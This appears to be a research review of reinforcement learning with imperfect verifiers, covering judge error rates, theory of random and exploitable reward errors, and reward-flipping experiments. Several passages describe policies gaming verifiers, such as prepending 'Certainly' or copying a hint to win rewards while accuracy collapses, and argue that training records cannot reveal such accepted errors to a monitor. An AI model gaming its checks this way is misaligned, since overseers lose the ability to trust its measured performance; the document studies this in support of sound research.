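Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. The mathematics problems, 2,347 in all, ranged from school exercises to competition questions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors did not come from a harder set of problems.

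On the answers of Qwen3-32B, the judge's J could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the different kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, so each later step looks sound. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

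Problem difficulty mainly affects how often judges reject correct answers. A judge without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares results, so it may reject a correct response when its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, the judge's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of mistaken rejections. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that false negatives rose from 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest.

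Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training, so the change in a judge's accuracy during a real run is unknown. Accuracy may fall less as the policy improves if the judge sees the reference answer, because it doesn't have to find the mistake itself. Still, a judge's error rate on a weak policy's answers is poor evidence of its error rate on a stronger policy's answers.

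### How many rewards go to wrong responses

Let p be the share of a policy's responses that are correct, FPR the verifier's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate. The share of rewarded responses that are wrong is then:

(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR]

If a verifier has a 5% false positive rate and no false negatives, the share of rewards that go to wrong responses depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 1,000 responses include 100 correct ones, which all earn a reward, and 900 wrong ones, 45 of which also earn one. So 45 of 145 rewards, or 31%, go to wrong responses. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the verifier accepts all 800 correct responses and 10 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 1% of rewards go to wrong responses.

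A fixed false-positive rate does the most harm early in training and on hard questions. A policy with an average accuracy of 80% may still never solve some questions, and every reward it receives on those is a mistake. If its errors were independent, a verifier with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of accepting at least one of eight wrong responses.

This benefit is smaller if the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves. Suppose the false-positive rate is 32% when the policy is right 10% of the time and 83% when it is right 80% of the time, with no false negatives. Zhou and colleagues measured these two false-positive rates, but the accuracies are invented for this example. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers then falls from 74% to 17%. With a constant false-positive rate of 32%, it would have fallen to 7%.

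### What decides which way a verifier leans

Verifiers such as mathematics rules and the pylint tests, which accept only responses that match something specific, tend to reject correct ones. Verifiers that pass any response unless they find a fault tend to accept wrong ones, because a test suite can find faults only on the inputs it tries and a judge without a reference answer can reject only the mistakes it detects. Repository tests have both weaknesses, which is why OpenAI and Rajan could find opposite errors in the same benchmark.

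Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that whether a verifier errs towards accepting or rejecting depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model. Rules can accept too much when they check only a stand-in for the task. On a logic benchmark where models had to infer a general rule, the checker looked only at the predicted labels, so a model could pass by listing a label for each example. Tests usually accept too much, but most of those that Sonnet 4 wrote had bugs that made them reject the reference patch.

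The direction of a reward model's errors also depends on the score threshold for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. A developer could lower the threshold so that AceMath-7B-RM rejects fewer correct answers, but it would then accept more wrong ones.

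## What theory predicts when the reward is sometimes wrong

How a verifier's errors affect training depends on the kind of error as well as the error rates. The simplest theory assumes that all errors are random, in which case J determines whether training moves the policy towards correct answers or away from them. That theory doesn't cover exploitable errors, which need a separate one.

### Random errors shrink the training signal

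Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. If r* is the reward that a perfect verifier would give, either 1 or 0, one formula covers both cases:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × r*

Here J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a correct response has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.1. The false-positive rate works like a bonus given to every response. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group average removes this bonus and leaves only the part multiplied by J.

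Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. After subtracting this average, correct responses average +0.42 and wrong ones −0.28. With a perfect verifier, the average reward would be 0.40, and the two figures would be +0.60 and −0.40. The errors make both figures 0.7 times as large but don't change their signs, so the update still favours correct responses.

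These figures are averages over many groups. In a single group of eight, a few verifier errors can, by chance, give wrong responses higher rewards than correct ones.

The factor J is older than RLVR. Gupta and Joshi trace it to *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020), by Wang, Liu and Li, where it is the determinant of the table of verdict probabilities. For the example verifier, the determinant is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7.

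GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors also change. If the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of all responses, the standard deviation is √(*a*(1 − *a*)). The table shows the resulting gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses.

| Share of responses that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the example verifier | Ratio |
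|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 2.04 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 0.36 |

At 40% the two standard deviations are almost equal, so the ratio is close to J. On questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right, a perfect verifier gives nearly every response the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the gap. Random errors make the rewards vary more, which undoes much of that enlargement. The same error rates therefore remove more of the signal on these questions.

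### From one update to a whole training run

Rad and colleagues used this gap to work out how a policy changes over a whole run. Their model treats each question separately and sorts the possible responses into a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong. It also assumes small updates and replaces the results of individual groups with their averages. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. With one correct approach and one wrong one, w changes at this rate:

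dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J/σ is the gap in the table above. The factor w(1 − w) appears twice. First, an update compares correct rollouts with wrong ones, and w(1 − w) is small when either kind is rare. Second, the update changes the log odds of a wrong response, log(w/(1 − w)), and a given change in the log odds changes the probability less when w is near 0 or 1. With a perfect verifier, a policy therefore learns fastest on questions it gets right half the time, about 12 times as fast as on questions it gets right 5% of the time.

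Everything in the equation except J is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong responses, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the policy learns the correct answer.
- If J is zero, the average update is zero. Chance differences between groups can still move the policy, but in no particular direction.
- If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

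Under this theory, a coin-flip reward gives no learning signal on average, so the gains that some models make from random rewards need another explanation. The theory also implies that no verifier can help if the policy never produces a correct response, because training then has nothing correct to reinforce.

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that when J is positive, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends. The delay can be long. According to the equation, compared with training with a perfect verifier, a policy that starts at 40% correct needs about 65% more updates to reach 90% with the example verifier, and more than three times as many to reach 99%. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, the rewards keep varying even when the policy is almost always right, and the advantages no longer grow as the remaining mistakes become rare. In the long run, w then falls in proportion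 to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of updates.

Rad and colleagues extend the equation to questions with several correct approaches. When J is positive, the correct approach that was most common at the start eventually takes almost all of the probability, even though the verifier treats all correct approaches equally. The probability left on wrong responses spreads more evenly among them. Clipping has little effect on these results when each update is small, because the probabilities then change too little to reach the clipping limit.

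### The test on programming problems

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly flipped some to produce chosen error rates. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

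| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J. The size of the collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain, because the equation gives an initial push away from correct answers less than a third as strong as the initial push towards them in the run with 70% false positives. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and gave zero reward. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

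The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. False positives slow learning more than false negatives do, and Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard deviation of the rewards. On a question that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts 3.8% of responses. All of these are correct, and the small standard deviation gives each one a larger advantage. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74% of responses, most of them wrong. The gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

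In practice the difference is smaller than these figures suggest. With eight rollouts, a verifier that accepts 3.8% of responses gives no reward in about 73% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The equation also predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy is right more than half the time. The result of 16.0% against 14.6% is therefore evidence about a weak policy on hard problems, and doesn't show that false positives always do more harm at the same J.

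The experiment is a weak test of the prediction that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. All the noisy runs finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 updates are too few to establish where they would have ended up. A second experiment comes closer to testing the prediction. The researchers trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network helps to assign credit to individual tokens. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% in runs with positive J, stayed at 21–22% in a run with J near zero, and fell to 1–3% when J was negative.

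### A KL penalty changes the endpoint

With a KL penalty, random errors can lower final accuracy however long training lasts. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the reference model balances the reward. Let L(w) be the log odds of a wrong response, w_ref the reference model's probability of a wrong response and β the strength of the penalty. For one correct approach and one wrong one, the balance is:

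β × [L(w) − L(w_ref)] = −(J/σ) × w(1 − w)

Suppose the reference model is wrong 60% of the time and β is 0.1. With a perfect verifier, the policy settles at about 8.5% wrong responses. With the example verifier, it settles at about 16%, and more training doesn't close the gap. A developer would have to weaken the penalty or improve the verifier.

If J is zero, the penalty holds the policy at the reference model's accuracy. If J is negative, the penalty prevents a complete collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference model.

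### When the policy can choose its errors

If a verifier's false positives are exploitable, the policy can raise its reward by producing more wrong answers that the verifier accepts, even if J is high at the start.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which also predates RLVR, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward is sometimes false. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's result that even a few situations with false rewards can make an agent perform almost as badly as possible.

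Moya and colleagues analysed training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. In their model, training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction in which small parameter changes raise that rate fastest. The model leaves out sampling noise and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They asked when the share of accepted responses that are wrong, here called h, will grow.

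The answer depends on how the parameters link three kinds of response. Let c be the gradient of the log of the total probability of correct responses, f the same gradient for false positives, and r the same for rejected responses. The share h grows exactly when:

(f − c) · (c − r) + h × |f − c|² > 0

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.

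Moya and colleagues call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with h because false positives contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewards. Training therefore reinforces false positives more strongly as the policy produces more of them. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also make false positives more likely relative to correct ones. If it is negative, it counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

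### Three responses with separate parameters

The simplest case has one question and three possible responses: a correct one, a false positive and one that the verifier rejects. Each has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the three exponentials. The responses share no parameters, so the leakage term is −1 and |f − c|² is 2. The condition becomes 2h − 1 > 0, so the share of false positives grows only if they already outnumber correct responses.

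This happens because the gradient raises the score of each accepted response at a rate equal to that response's probability times the probability of rejection. If the policy gives the correct response 40% of the time, the false positive 20% and the rejected response 40%, the correct response's score rises at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the false positive's at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. By the time the verifier accepts 94% of responses, the false positive's share of accepted responses has fallen from 33% to 20%.

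If the two accepted responses swap their starting probabilities, training favours the false positive instead, and its share rises from 67% to 80%. Correctness first rises from 20% to almost 23%, because training takes probability away from the rejected response. It then falls to 19% as probability moves from the correct response to the false positive, while the reward keeps rising. Correctness can therefore improve while the share of false positives grows. It falls only when the shift towards false positives lowers it by more than the rise in acceptance raises it.

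The verifier gives both accepted responses the same reward, so training favours whichever is more common at the start, much as it favours the most common correct approach in Rad and colleagues' model.

### How shared features change the condition

A language model uses almost all the same parameters to generate different responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. False positives can therefore become more common even if they start as a minority, or less common even if they start as a majority.

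Moya and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with eight questions, 48 responses to each and four parameters shared by all the responses. All accepted responses shared one feature. A second feature distinguished the false positives among them, where it averaged +1, from the correct responses, where it averaged −1. The researchers varied the second feature's average among rejected responses. At the start, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the policy's responses, and 30% of those were wrong.

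| Average second feature of rejected responses | Starting share above which false positives gain ground | Correctness when 30% of accepted responses start out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0% | Rises briefly, then falls |
| −0.5 | 25% | Rises, then falls |
| +0.5 | 75% | Rises throughout |

The rejected responses matter because training moves the policy away from them. Suppose the second feature is negative for responses that work through a problem in full and positive for those that take a shortcut. If most rejected responses are failed attempts at full working, training pushes the policy away from full working and towards the shortcut. If most are failed shortcuts, training favours correct responses.

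The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start also matters. With rejected responses at −0.5, correctness rose throughout when this share was 10% and fell throughout when it was 50%. An audit that reports only the false-positive rate would omit both the current share and how closely rejected responses resemble accepted ones.

The pattern also appeared in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model trained with GRPO to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before GRPO, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% false positives and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.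 The researchers designed the task to make the shortcut easy, so the result confirms that the mechanism works under GRPO but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

No matter how long training runs, its record of prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients can't be relied on to reveal this shift. To prove this, Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds with the same questions, policy, verifier and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in one world, while some are wrong in the other.

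Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same first question and sample the same response. The verifier gives the same verdict in both because it doesn't use the response's true correctness, so the updates are identical. The same holds at every later step, so the two records never differ. A monitor that reads only the record must either raise an alarm in both runs, which is a false alarm in the first, or raise none and miss the errors in the second.

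Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose one world has both correct responses and false positives among those accepted, and in a second world the correct ones are wrong and the wrong ones are correct. The records are again identical, so a monitor makes the same prediction about any accepted response in both worlds and is right in only one. Its chance of error is therefore 50% or more in at least one of the worlds.

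The same swap shows that no remedy based on the record can be guaranteed to work. If a change to training makes false positives rarer and correct responses no rarer in one world, it makes correct responses rarer and false positives no rarer in the other. A KL penalty has the same limit. It can restrict how far the probability of false positives moves from its level in the reference model, but it doesn't ensure that the probability falls. For example, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, which could be an increase.

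These results are about guarantees and don't mean that every monitor fails. Outside knowledge can rule out one of the two worlds. For example, anyone who knows that a train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour takes 3 hours to cover 240 kilometres can tell that "3 minutes" is wrong, regardless of the verifier's output. Audits of accepted responses provide the same kind of knowledge, and Moya and colleagues also use these audits to correct training.

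### Where real training departs from the theory

Rad and colleagues' equation applies to one question at a time, so J can be negative for some questions even when its average is high. If the answer key for the train question gives "4 hours", the verifier rewards only that wrong answer, so J is negative for that question. The equation then predicts that the policy will unlearn the correct answer. A real policy shares its parameters across questions, so training on correctly marked questions may counteract this, but the equation doesn't include such effects.

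Error rates also change during training. The equation allows for this because it uses the value of J at each moment. A policy can therefore learn at first and later stall or get worse. This could happen with a judge like the one in Zhou and colleagues' study, which accepted far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's.

Real training runs are finite and take sizeable steps with small groups. A delay that unlimited training would make up for therefore lowers accuracy when the training budget runs out. When errors cluster on the same question, more groups produce no update than if the errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet studied how clustered errors interact with group size.

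Moya and colleagues' growth condition makes different simplifying assumptions: a verifier that never rejects a correct response, a fixed set of questions and exact gradients. If the verifier does reject some correct responses, the condition still describes the balance among accepted responses, but no longer determines total correctness. Real training uses sampled gradients and optimisers that rescale each step. The condition holds only for the current policy, so it can't predict a whole run from the starting point.

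Neither theory covers exploitable errors together with GRPO's normalisation, the combination that matters most for real verifiers. Rad and colleagues include the normalisation but assume random errors, while Moya and colleagues allow exploitable errors but leave the normalisation out. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training.

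## Experiments that flip rewards at random

To study random errors, researchers randomly reverse a chosen share of a trusted verifier's verdicts during training, then score the trained model with the original verifier. They measure the effect of the errors by comparing this model with one trained on the unaltered verdicts. Reversing a share p of all verdicts gives J = 1 − 2p, so J is 0.8 with 10% flips, 0.2 with 40% and zero with 50%. The theory of random errors predicts that any flip rate below 50% slows learning without lowering the final accuracy.

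Some experiments produced results close to this prediction, but others showed large performance losses at moderate flip rates. The size of the loss depends partly on whether a flip reverses the reward for one response or for every response to a question.

### Flips that reverse a whole group

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, with four rollouts per question and no KL penalty. When they flipped the rewards for a question, they flipped them for all four rollouts.

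The model started at 5% on MATH-500. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Lower flip rates gave peaks close to the clean one, and training collapsed at 50%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also learned with 40% flips, though noticeably more slowly, but the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with 30% flips. Lv and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated each run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

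In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, using 16 rollouts per problem, clipping and no KL penalty. They repeated their main runs three to six times. The reward is the share of a problem's three tests that the program passes. Each time a problem came up, there was a probability p that they reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts together. The table gives the average reward on 90 other problems, measured with the true test results at two fixed points late in training.

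| Groups flipped | Late score | Loss in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | 0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | 8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses are small when up to 20% of rewards are flipped, but the intervals include losses of almost 3 points. The intervals also account only for variation between runs on the same 90 problems, not for how results might differ on new problems.

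Training with 40% noise made the model less reliable but did not reduce the range of problems it could solve. Its best pass@1, counting only programs that passed all three tests, was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. The best pass@16 was 89.4% in both cases.

With 50% flips, the late score averaged 0.355, below the model's 0.487 before training, but these runs reached an average peak of 0.599. One reason for the peak may be that Plesner and colleagues never reversed the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers properly. Some of the gain at lower noise rates may therefore also come from better formatting rather than better programming.

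A smaller check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave a similar result. Qwen3 8B started at 54.0% and peaked at 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of rewards flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. Each figure comes from one run, with a different training algorithm.

### Why flips of single responses cost more

In the train example, reversing all eight rewards changes the advantages from +1.29 to −1.29 for correct rollouts and from −0.77 to +0.77 for wrong ones, which exactly reverses the update. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one.

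Flipping the rewards of single responses also gives a J of 0.8, but it adds errors to groups that would otherwise have none. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, clean rewards produce no update. Reversing all 16 rewards still produces none, because they remain equal. But if each reward has its own 10% chance of being wrong, 81% of such groups contain at least one flip. The update then favours some correct responses over others at random. The same happens in groups where every response is wrong.

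Flipping the rewards of single responses can also shrink the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses more than flipping those of whole groups does. If the policy is right 95% of the time, flipping rewards for 10% of single responses halves the gap in large groups, while flipping them for 10% of whole groups reduces it by a fifth.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at a rate of 10%. Flipping the results of whole groups lowered the peak score by 0.9 points for Qwen3 8B and 0.5 for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. Flipping the results of single responses lowered it by 3.6 and 3.9 points, respectively, and flipping single test results lowered it by 4.6 and 3.0.

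These comparisons rest on one or two runs for each single-response setting, but another part of the study gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The researchers varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, but decided whether to flip rewards for a whole group of responses at once. Swapping the two rates under this design barely changes the distribution of advantages, so the sweep can't show which kind of error does more harm. Peak scores within these swapped pairs still differed by up to 2.6 points. The losses from single-response noise are somewhat larger and appeared in both models.

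El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses and found larger losses. They mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with a KL penalty. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any correction for the noise.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
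| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

On the harder MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 39.5% at a J of 0.7 and to 24.9% at 0.3. Qwen3-1.7B lost 9.2 and 14.7 points at the same two levels, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 1.8 and 0.2. Across all the uncorrected runs, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

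These results contradict a claim by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together because they thought that flipping single responses would only slow learning and barely affect the final result. They gave no experiment to support this. At a J of 0.8, flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 0.6 points late in training, while single-response noise lowered the scores of the two small models in the table by 3.2 and 5.6 points. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it agrees with the direct comparison by Plesner and colleagues.

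### Replacing the tests with a judging model

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with rewards from a judge, a language model that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

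Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Training with the smaller judge gave a much worse result than training with 30% random group flips. The reward rose while the true score fell, which is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit the judge, though the researchers didn't identify a specific exploit. They did only one training run with each judge and measured each judge's accuracy on the responses of the policy it was training, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the judge's precision.

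### Wrong answers that stay in the key

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose questions at random and replaced their reference answers with a wrong answer that the model often gave. The policy trained on the same wrong answers repeatedly, because it went through the 2,048 training questions about 15 times. In the experiments described so far, the flips changed each time a question came up, or affected questions that the policy trained on at most about once. Rahman, Shen and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts and a weak KL penalty.

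Most models scored close to their results with clean data when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Their results on graph puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, deteriorated once 50% of the answers were wrong. Llama's results on mathematics and science also deteriorated from that level.

Making 70% of reference answers wrong does less damage than flipping 70% of verdicts, because the verifier still rejects any wrong response that doesn't match the wrong reference. Flipping 70% of verdicts would give a J of −0.4. If 70% of references are wrong and 30% of a model's wrong responses match them, the average false-negative rate is 70% and the average false-positive rate is 21%, so J is positive, at 0.09.

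### Does noise only slow learning?

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why some found much larger losses than others.

| Study | Tasks | Algorithm | KL penalty | What each error affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Mathematics | PPO | None | All rollouts for a question |
| Plesner and colleagues | Python problems | GRPO | None | A group, a response or a test |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles | GRPO | Weak | A question's reference answer, throughout training |
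| El Mansouri and colleagues | Mathematics | Mostly Dr. GRPO | Yes | A single response |

If noise only slows learning, a noisy run should catch up with a clean one if trained for longer. The evidence for this is weak. Lv and colleagues stopped their plots at 150 steps because accuracy had levelled off, and the run with 40% flips was still below the clean one. Plesner and colleagues continued some runs well past the late measurements, for up to 479 steps. Including the later scores raised the average peak from 0.893 to 0.896 with 20% flips but left it at 0.817 with 40%.

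Neither result rules out an eventual recovery, because the slow final improvement that Rad and colleagues predict would look like a plateau in a short run. But their equation leaves out chance differences between groups. In a real run with a constant learning rate, misleading updates keep moving the policy in the wrong direction, so noise could lower the final accuracy even without a KL penalty.

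**The KL penalty.** El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that noise lowers final accuracy under a fixed KL penalty, but the size of the loss depends on the penalty's strength, β. In the earlier example, β was 0.1 and 16% of the final responses were wrong. With β at 0.001, which Rahman and colleagues used, the same equation gives less than 0.5% wrong responses. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain why Llama did worse in their study, and it can't explain the losses in the two studies that had no penalty. It may account for part of the losses El Mansouri and colleagues found.

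El Mansouri and colleagues' main training objective has no clipping. When they added it in a separate test, it made the updates more stable but didn't remove the bias from the errors. Other results also suggest that clipping matters little here. Rahman and colleagues made one update per batch, so the probabilities never reached the clipping limit, and most of their models still tolerated 30% wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues used clipping, and performance still fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points with 10% single-response noise.

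Lv and colleagues argue that only models with strong reasoning from pretraining can tolerate noise, because even their wrong answers contain useful reasoning that training can reinforce. To test this, they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using stock phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% and later declined as responses grew too long to finish. This suggests that most of Qwen's gain in their set-up didn't depend on correct verdicts, which would also explain why reversing 40% of the verdicts did so little harm.

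Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model more directly by changing it. They pretrained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then trained it to imitate written-out reasoning on 43,500 problems. The resulting model improved under RLVR even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. The standard instruction-tuned Llama didn't, and neither did the base model trained on the reasoning examples without the extra pretraining. A model given the extra pretraining and then trained on solutions without the reasoning improved modestly.

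The experiment shows that preparation before RLVR can make learning possible at this level of noise. It doesn't measure how much the noise reduced the better-prepared model's performance, which would require a run without the noise from the same starting point.

The researchers attribute Llama's difficulty to memorisation. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answers, so it was learning to give the wrong answers too. The reasoning in Llama's correct responses also supported the final answer less often than in Qwen's, as judged by a language model.

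Weakness in Llama models can't be the whole explanation. In El Mansouri and colleagues' MATH runs, Llama-3.2-3B lost at most 1.8 points, while Qwen3-4B lost up to 27.4. A small loss can also mean that the model gained little from clean training, so there was little to lose when noise was added.

### Llama at 30% flips

Llama-3.1-8B's fall to zero in the study by Lv and colleagues is the clearest conflict with the theory. With 30% of rewards flipped, J is 0.4, so the policy should have improved, though slowly. Limited training could explain a small gain but not the loss of abilities the model already had.

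Other studies found less extreme effects. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Python problems, its peak score was 0.643 with 20% group flips and 0.658 with clean rewards. They also used no KL penalty, so its absence alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. Their Llama runs lost much of their peak score later in training, with clean rewards as well as flipped ones.

The training algorithm may be part of the reason. If a weak model gets all its responses to a question wrong, flipping the rewards for that question gives every response a reward of 1. GRPO makes no update from a group with identical rewards. PPO compares each reward with an estimate from a second network, which has no information about which questions were flipped. The wrong responses therefore all score higher than estimated, and PPO reinforces them. On average, the unflipped questions should outweigh these mistakes,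 but individual updates can be large and misleading, especially for a model that is rarely right. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same Llama model with both algorithms on the same flipped questions.

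## Experiments with errors that follow a pattern

Suppose two verifiers accept every correct response and 20% of wrong ones. The first picks which wrong responses to accept at random. The second accepts wrong responses that contain the word "Certainly", which initially appears in 20% of the policy's wrong responses. Both verifiers start with a J of 0.8. With the first, the policy can't make a wrong response more likely to be accepted. With the second, each rewarded wrong response makes the policy more likely to write "Certainly". Once every response contains the word, the verifier accepts everything and J is 0.

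Systematic false negatives tend to become rarer instead, because the policy learns to avoid whatever the verifier rejects.

### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could introduce one error at a time into a perfect verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each sum got four rollouts and was used only once. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new sums after training.

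| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
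| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random. The runs that ended between 64% and 69% may therefore have gained less than they seem to have.

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. They say that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay learning, with accuracy ending close to the clean result. That is true of Qwen but not of OLMo, at least within 500 steps. OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected a random half of its correct answers, and 8.9 points below when the verifier required the formula marker.

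Training reached a plateau when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50 it accepted almost every response, so the rewards in each group were nearly all equal. The policy could get close to the right answer and gained nothing from getting the last digits right. The "Certainly" run also reached a plateau. The policy started its responses with that word and then mostly reasoned as usual. Qwen's pass@16 was 90.0%, against 91.0% after clean training, so it could still solve nearly as many sums, but less reliably.

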